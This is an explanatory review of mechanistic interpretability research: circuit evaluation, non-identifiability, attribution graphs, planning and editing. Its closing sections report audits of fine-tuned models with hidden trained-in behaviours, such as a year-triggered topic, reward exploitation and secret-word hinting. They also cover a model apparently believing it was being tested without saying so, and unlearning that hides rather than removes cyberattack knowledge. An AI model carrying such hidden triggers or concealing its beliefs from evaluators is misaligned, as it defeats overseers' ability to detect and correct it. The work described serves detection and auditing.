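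Some of these differences arise because each kind of ablation tests a different claim. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler produced its weights. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every text. The circuit must include this edge if ablation sets it to zero, which destroys the position information, but can omit it if ablation substitutes its value from another text, which changes nothing. Three automated methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit on this task, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" with the same ablation that the methods used.

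In the indirect-object task, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation tests for one that picks the right name, given that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers state which task they mean, describe the ablation exactly, and report the worst cases as well as the average. If a circuit consists of particular edges, researchers should test it by ablating edges.

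Many studies don't follow the last recommendation. They find a set of edges but then keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the set, so they score a much larger graph than the one in the diagram. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Several explanations that all pass

Even if researchers agreed on a test, more than one explanation could pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem, called *non-identifiability*, in a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR without error.

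They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. To see how one neuron can have several, suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If only a 2 counts as "on", the neuron computes AND. If a 1 also counts, it computes OR. Both descriptions fit the activations perfectly, and later neurons can be described in a way that is consistent with either one.

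The researchers also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. To test a match, they changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and compared the two outputs. This is stricter than comparing outputs alone, because it tests the intermediate steps. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median network had 38 combinations of a circuit and a description with two neurons per hidden layer, and 910,000 with five. The number fell when the networks had to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. A language model has far more to compute than one logic gate, so it may have less room for alternative explanations. XOR is also an easy test for an explanation to pass, because it has only four different inputs (apart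 from added noise).

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but one can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Each gave the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They conclude that a task has many faithful circuits and that, unlike backup heads, all of them are active in normal operation.

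In their own experiment, removing the first circuit lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 edges of the second circuit were still there. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when other parts of the model are off. In the second case, it would have the same weakness as the six pieces for "her".

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three edges, which picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It goes from the input through the first MLP layer to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. The head gets no input for its queries or keys, so where it attends can't depend on the text. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The three-edge circuit probably works because the repeated name appears twice, so the head lowers its logit twice.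 The full model solves the task differently, using name movers that attend to the right name and raise its logit.

How many circuits pass also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran another method, Edge Pruning, from different random starts. The two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined edges when circuits only had to produce the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

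Different circuits can also describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits from five Pythia models, for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but edges that appeared in only one group of circuits also helped with the other tokens. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. On this view, many redundant edges work equally well, so a search for circuits picks among them almost arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues' results partly fit this view, because 11 edges shared by many of their circuits still gave over 90% accuracy.

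### Does an explanation have to be unique?

If a circuit lets an engineer predict and control a model, it may not matter that another circuit would do so as well. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

But two circuits may agree only on the prompts researchers have tried, unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which agree on every experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations which fit the same data can diverge arbitrarily on new data. So anyone who wants to use a circuit to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs still has to choose between the two circuits.

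Méloux and colleagues question the obvious rule of choosing the smallest circuit, because they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) borrows further criteria from the philosophy of science, including how fruitful an explanation is and how hard it is to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil its fit, and the neuron that computes either AND or OR does badly by this standard.

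More demanding experiments could also rule out some of the candidates. The three-edge circuit predicts that the model will get the name right no matter where head 7 of layer 10 attends, which is easy to check in the full model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers whose circuit reproduces a behaviour claim only to have found one circuit for it, rather than the only one.

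### Stability across prompts and methods

If small changes to the data or settings produce a different circuit, one should be careful about interpreting individual edges. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56.

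Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) got this value on average when they drew new samples from the same set of prompts and searched again (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*). They used EAP-IG, a gradient-based method for ranking edges, on three tasks and three models. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an index of 0.80. They suggest an index of 0.8 under resampling, with at least 100 samples, as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

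Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean effect. Plain edge attribution patching increased this variation, often to a standard deviation larger than the mean.

The choice of settings can matter even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant's circuit for the indirect-object task had an index of only 0.07 with the typical circuit. However, the circuits in that comparison had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Bad circuits would be expected to differ from one another, so this result is little evidence about good ones. The researchers also note that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because more data or better estimates might reduce the instability.

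A stable circuit may still not be about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, separate *consistency*, which means that the same parts recur across examples of a task, from *specificity*, which means that they matter more for this task than for others. They took the top 10% of parts for each example, in five models and six tasks, and defined a task's circuit as the parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. The table gives the results for EAP-IG:

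| Parts | Share of a typical example's circuit that recurs | Is the circuit specific to its task? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | Hardly: removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | Yes: removing its own circuit does far more damage |

For heads and layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Much of the overlap between circuits consists of MLP layers that nearly every task needs. Neurons are specific to a task, but few of them recur across its examples, perhaps partly because the examples differ in content. Two science questions from the same task can require quite different facts.

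Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with RelP, the other method they used. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and layers had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

### Statistical tests

A faithfulness score of 87% sounds good, but it is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect circuit or a random one would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests of what one would expect from an ideal circuit:

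- *Equivalence.* The circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts, and worse on the other half. A circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails, even if its average score is close.
- *Independence.* After the circuit has gone, the rest of the model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
- *Minimality.* Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

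They applied the tests to six known circuits. The two that a compiler had written into the weights passed all three tests. Two others came from very small transformers: a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the last two tests, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The two from GPT-2 small, for identifying indirect objects and predicting later years, passed none. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and half of those in the circuit for years, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

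These circuits are still far better than chance. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. However, the first two strict tests are easier to pass with a small sample, because a circuit passes if the data show no clear difference or relationship. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real failure.

Running the same analysis on a network with random weights gives another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it tested so many regions without correcting for chance. The paper lists cases where probes, SAEs and circuit searches also produce plausible explanations of random networks.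 Drori's pruned circuit for a nonsense task raises the same concern. A random network is easy to build, but a better result on the trained model only shows that the result depends on training, and the explanation could still be wrong.

Researchers try many circuits and adjust them as they go. If 100 worthless circuits each have a 5% chance of passing a test, about five will pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses this with error bounds that stay valid no matter how often researchers check the results or when they stop.

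### Why an attribution graph is not a computational graph

A computational graph includes the function at each node, so one can run it on an input to get the output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs for "her" are only attribution graphs, from which one can't calculate the output without the original model.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, x and y, which are both 2 on the current prompt. A common way to measure the influence of an input is to multiply its value by the gradient:

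| Function | Output at (2, 2) | Influence of x | Influence of y | Output if x is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| xy/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two attribution graphs have identical edges, but the first unit adds its inputs, so it still responds when one is missing, while the second needs both inputs. An explanation of the computation would have to include this difference.

Gradients can also get the size of an influence wrong, as they do in attribution patching. Consider an attention head that chooses between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. Softmax gives the first token an attention weight of 0.99995, which is so close to 1 that a small change in the token's score barely affects it. Multiplying the gradient by the score gives an influence of about 0.0005. But setting that score to 0 would drop the weight to 0.5, so the gradient understates the effect about a thousandfold.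 Braun and colleagues warn that their graphs will tend to underestimate influence through such *saturated* heads.

Attribution graphs built with transcoders freeze attention, so they avoid this error only by leaving the effect out. The frozen attention and the error corrections apply to a single prompt, so one can't run these graphs on another prompt either. Braun and colleagues plan to study how their pieces combine inside the MLP neurons, which would supply some of the missing functions.

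### The right parts with the wrong labels

Ablation tests show whether the parts of a circuit matter. The results don't depend on how researchers label those parts, so a circuit can pass every such test and still be mislabelled.

Several labels in the princess graphs describe only part of what a piece does. One of the pieces that carry gender responds to female names and text about women, but also to a range of other contexts, some of them apparently scientific, so "female" describes it well on this prompt but poorly in general. Another piece matters when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other things, but its automatically generated label doesn't mention this.

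The matching circuit for "The prince lost his crown" also has six pieces. Four of them respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones, so the label "male", chosen by analogy with the princess, does not quite fit. When Braun and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the prince's six pieces, the model predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the default and that the model says "her" only when something indicates a woman, which the original prompt alone would not have revealed.

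To test a label, researchers have to use it to predict something. Goodfire's 2026 study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did this for descriptions of single neurons, using a simulation test. Circuit studies rarely test their labels this way.

### From one set of prompts to another

A circuit may also be correct for the prompts researchers used to find it but wrong for others. Braun and colleagues tested the six pieces for "her" on "The lady lost her crown". With all other pieces turned off, the probability of "her" was again 0.895, so in this test the circuit also worked for a new noun. With the other pieces set to random strengths, the probability fell to 0.275, whereas in the princess prompt it had risen to 0.969.

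*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this more broadly by finding separate circuits for variants of the same task. Each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. In some pairs, including several from the indirect-object task, neither circuit did. The paper presents this as its strongest evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for what people regard as a single task. Non-identifiability is another possible reason. If several circuits fit the first variant, the search may have picked one that doesn't generalise to the second, even though another would have.

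The copying circuits in the Pythia models did carry over, but the prompts in that test differed only in how common their tokens were. Changing the form of the task seems to be a harder test. The choice of prompts also matters because the same paper shows that a search over a mixture of two tasks can merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Testing the circuit on each kind of prompt separately could reveal this, but a good average score on the mixture would not.

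## Cost, automation and practical use

Explanations that pass stricter tests tend to have more parts. The list of parts behind "her", for example, grew from six to 150 under the adversarial test. Researchers have to find these parts and then understand them. This means learning the units once per model, reading a graph once per prompt, and combining graphs if they want an account of the whole model.

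The table compares the main methods. The second column gives a model that is among the largest each has handled.

| Method | Large model studied | What must be trained first | Units in one explanation | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching heads and layers | Llama-3.1 8B | Nothing | 26 heads for indirect objects in GPT-2 small | Write contrasting prompts, work out what each head does |
| Transcoder graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku; Qwen-3 14B with open tools | Transcoders for every MLP layer | Often hundreds of nodes after pruning | Label and group features, choose interventions |
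| Reading bilinear weights | 335 million parameters | The model itself, plus SAEs | Not tied to a prompt; about two directions per feature | Choose a feature and interpret its directions |
| Neuron circuits | Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | About 200 neurons for verb agreement | Pick out and group readable neurons |
| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | 67 million parameters | The pieces, plus a network that predicts which ones matter | About 205 pieces per token, 150 for one prediction | Trace and label the pieces |
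| Weight-sparse training | 14.8 million nonzero weights | The model itself, at 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute | 12 nodes and 9 edges for closing a string | Write a task, interpret each node |

The units differ so much in size that their counts aren't directly comparable. One head in GPT-2 small contains almost 200,000 weights, while a node in a weight-sparse model can be a single channel. Still, the shortest explanations come from models that researchers built for the purpose, while methods that need no training have been applied to larger models. Describing single neurons is only part of explaining a circuit, but researchers have done it in models bigger than Llama 3.1 8B. Tigges and colleagues did so in a 35-billion-parameter model, and Cammarata claims that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters.

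### Learning the units

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take a lot of compute to train because of their size. Draye and colleagues built the open-source library CLT-Forge because companies such as Anthropic don't release their own training software. They used it to train a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. The CLT has about a million features and 20 billion weights, though it imitates only part of a model with about 1 billion weights. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours.

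Storage is a problem too, because the CLT learns from activations at every layer. Saving them for this run would have taken about 20 terabytes. The library stores each number in 8 bits and compresses the result, which reduces the total to about 4 terabytes but introduces some error. Once few enough features are active, the library also saves computation by looking up only the write vectors of those features. In the Llama run, fewer than 100 features were active per token after a third of the training.

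Researchers can reuse transcoders that others have published, and the open-source program circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs from them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the program to study five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They report that their experiments can run on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory and take about a day on one with 140. They also recommend 3 terabytes of disk space.

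The website Neuronpedia lets people trace graphs for their own prompts, steer models, and search more than 50 million features and other vectors. In 2026, it announced that circuit-tracer could support any transformer. Software is therefore no longer the main obstacle to circuit studies of large open models. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the scarcity of such studies partly to the lack of published transcoders for these models.

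Neurons avoid this cost entirely. Parameter decomposition doesn't, though targeting only the parts needed for a chosen set of texts makes it much cheaper.

### Reading one graph

The 158-piece graph that Braun and colleagues built for the bracket prompt "< u , v >" shows how much work it can take to interpret a graph. In the third layer's attention alone, they had to interpret two query, four key, nine value and fourteen output pieces. One output piece in the second layer seems to be active from an opening delimiter until a closing one, but they couldn't work out which delimiters. For the princess prompt, they didn't try to understand the whole graph.

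The effort did lead to a new prediction. None of the query pieces seemed to depend on the comma before "v", so the model might also produce a closing bracket straight after "u". It does, but with a probability of only 0.119, compared with 0.547 after "v".

Labelling is the easiest step to automate. CLT-Forge runs millions of tokens through the model, saves the texts on which each feature is most active, and can pass them to a language model that writes a description. Such labels can omit important information. For example, two of Braun and colleagues' query pieces tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever the text is about, but their automatic labels omit this.

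An AI agent can run experiments before it writes a description, as Tigges and colleagues' agents did for neurons. Their detection and simulation tests show whether a description contains useful information, but they don't test the neuron's role in a particular graph. Correctly describing a neuron as representing Texas, for example, doesn't prove that it helped produce "Austin".

Grouping features is generally harder to automate, as Ameisen and colleagues found with their supernodes, but a simple rule can work when researchers know what they are looking for. Hanna and Ameisen wanted to find features for a word that the model was about to use, such as "accountant". They selected features that were active on the last token of the prompt and that either raised the logit of the word or its beginning, or had the word in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most strongly. This gave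 similar results to searching by hand.

The same approach worked less well for rhymes. Qwen-3 represents a sound such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and these features respond to word fragments that are spelled inconsistently. Hanna and Ameisen's rule selected features whose ten most activating tokens were short, varied, and mostly shared a first vowel or last consonant. It was fairly precise but missed many relevant features.

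In CLT-Forge's visual interface, a user can define groups, draw connections between them and intervene on a whole group. The software handles the computation, but the user still chooses the groups and the experiments. Cammarata thinks agents should run many such experiments directly on a model's neurons.

### Combining many graphs

Braun and colleagues' full graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. Someone who already understood the princess graph would still have 65 new pieces to study. The number of new pieces must eventually fall, because the model uses only about 10,000 in total, but two prompts are too few to show how quickly. Larger models may have far more to combine, since the number of neurons needed per token grows with model size.

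A less laborious option is to study one question across many prompts. Hanna and Ameisen computed a graph for every example in their datasets, read some of them closely, and then measured how much influence passed through features they had selected by rule. This can't explain everything the model does on those prompts, but it can show whether a mechanism recurs.

Hanna and Ameisen also found that models used different circuits for choosing between "a" and "an" and for completing a rhyme, and that a model could plan in one task but not the other. They conclude that planning develops piecemeal, starting with common and important tasks. If so, an account of how a model plans would have to cover many separate mechanisms.

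### Planning a rhyme or an article

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also traced the Dallas prompt. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers changed features like this one, both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it changed.

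Hanna and Ameisen turned this result into a two-part definition of planning. In *forward planning*, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to produce words that prepare for it. For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to produce "is" next, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

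The definition requires more than a probe that can predict a future word. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce it.

The simplest task uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". In other tasks, it has to choose "is" or "are" to match an upcoming number, or "el" or "la" to match an upcoming Spanish noun, though the Spanish experiments were less successful.

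All five models identified more than 80% of the cases that needed "a", the more common article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fell in between. The smaller models could fail even when they knew what word would come next. On the number task, for example, they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

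In the graphs for the largest model, features for "accountant" excite features for saying "an". Three interventions tested whether the model relies on this route:

- **Removing the planning features.** Setting them to zero made correct predictions of "an" less likely but hardly affected "a".
- **Strengthening them.** Multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the models had got it wrong, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features didn't help.
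- **Blocking indirect effects.** When all other features stayed fixed, the effects were much weaker. The planning features therefore work largely through other features, instead of raising the logit of "an" directly.

Hanna and Ameisen give good evidence for planning one word ahead. "An accountant" could in effect be a single long word, in which case producing "an" would involve no planning, but they argue that this explanation is much less plausible for "is 1". Their evidence also suggests why the middle-sized models are unreliable, since far fewer planning features were active when these models failed than when they succeeded.

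The rhyming experiment tested longer plans. Qwen-3 32B wrote 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and each smaller model added a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels are enough to count as a rhyme. Its graphs suggest that it usually begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it attends back to the end of the first line, retrieves the rhyming sound, and finds a word that matches.

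To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so the features control a later word. But the rest of the second line didn't seem to prepare for that word. The researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both cases. By their definition, this is forward planning with little sign of backward planning.

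A few graphs contained features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase leading to the word, but the effect depended heavily on the strength of the intervention.

These results don't contradict the ones from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different and more capable model. Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason smaller models rarely plan. During pretraining, a model always receives the correct previous token, so if it would have written "a" instead of "an", it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure to plan. The largest model whose mechanisms they traced has 14 billion parameters, so the lack of long plans is weak evidence that the frontier models of late 2026 don't make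 them.

Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge a simpler alternative to the graphs, which is to train a probe for the planned word and then intervene along its direction. However, this would need a new probe for each task and would not reveal the intermediate features for saying "an". The graphs do show these features, which matter here because the definition of planning concerns how one representation leads to another.

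### Editing by hand or by fine-tuning

Editing allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure whether an edit works and what else it changes. Braun and colleagues made an edit that turned emoticons into surprised faces. It could not just make "o" more likely after every colon, because colons have many other uses.

Six pieces in the third layer's MLP respond to the beginnings of emoticons. Replacing the write vector of one of them required the decomposition but no training examples.

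For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Each training example contained the beginning of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the model for predicting "o" and penalised changes to its predictions on the surrounding tokens. The researchers then compared how much each method disturbed the model's other predictions for a given probability of "o":

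| Fine-tuning data | Side effects on the 20 tokens either side | Side effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | LoRA does better | The manual edit does better |
| 947 examples | LoRA does better | LoRA does better |

With only ten examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on the kind of text it was trained on but disturbed the model more on other text. The manual edit might therefore be useful when examples are scarce. They weren't scarce here, because the decomposition had been used to find the examples for fine-tuning.

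Braun and colleagues also say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to emoticons. However, the edit ignored the layer after the edited one, so a better choice of write vector might have fewer side effects. For now, fine-tuning is the better choice for anyone with about a thousand examples and no other use for a decomposition.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

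In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the texts that activate them, their automatically generated descriptions, and the words they promote.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers, such as probes, trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's write vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The neurons need no labels or further training, so one can try them as soon as a new concern arises.

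### Auditing fine-tuned models

The case for examining neurons is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model and gave the results to an AI auditor.

The figures come from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The test used 68 LoRA adapters, of which 58 gave a model a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean controls. Some inserted false facts or exploited flaws in a reward. Others made the model give hints about a secret word but never say it. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, without knowing what the training had been for:

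| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| All of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Neurons therefore account for 14 of the 35 percentage points gained. The larger gain came from steering along the directions of change, which doesn't require interpreting neurons.

In one case, a model had learned to talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times. This is probably because fine-tuning reuses neurons whose roles were already fixed in pretraining, so a change in a neuron with a known role is a clue to the new behaviour.

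The researchers knew what each model had been trained to do, so they could check the auditor's answers. Another instance of Claude Opus 5.5 graded those answers against descriptions of the training. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but the auditor and the grader may miss the same things. The percentages also cover only the models with hidden behaviours, so they don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a model that has none. In a real audit, the correct answers aren't known in advance, so someone would have to confirm each finding by other means.

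Circuit methods can help with that confirmation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which descriptions of activations suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers' main tool was the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, and they used attribution graphs, among other methods, to check its results in their case studies. This is a smaller role than reverse-engineering the model, but it suits attribution graphs well, because researchers can use them to test whether a cause suggested by a description influenced a particular response.

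### Checking whether a model has forgotten

*Unlearning* methods train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. The usual test is a set of multiple-choice questions. If accuracy on four-option questions falls to about 25%, the model seems to have lost that knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on a benchmark of 1,987 cybersecurity questions. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it for a letter from A to D. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Most of the methods therefore appear to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

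Examining individual neurons helped to show how these methods work. Some seem to install something like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test were of this kind. Others let the model work out the answer and then suppress it close to the output. They do this by strengthening neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again.

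However, much of the practical conclusion could be reached without studying neurons or other internals. Comparing answer probabilities was enough to show that the knowledge was still there. In 2024, Deeb and Roger had already reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other facts, which the models couldn't have deduced from the first set, returned to 88% of its original level.

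Some of the evidence from inside the models came from removing a single direction from the activations, which is simpler than the neuron analysis. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, this raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. The neuron analysis is more useful for designing a better unlearning method, which requires knowing what the current ones change.
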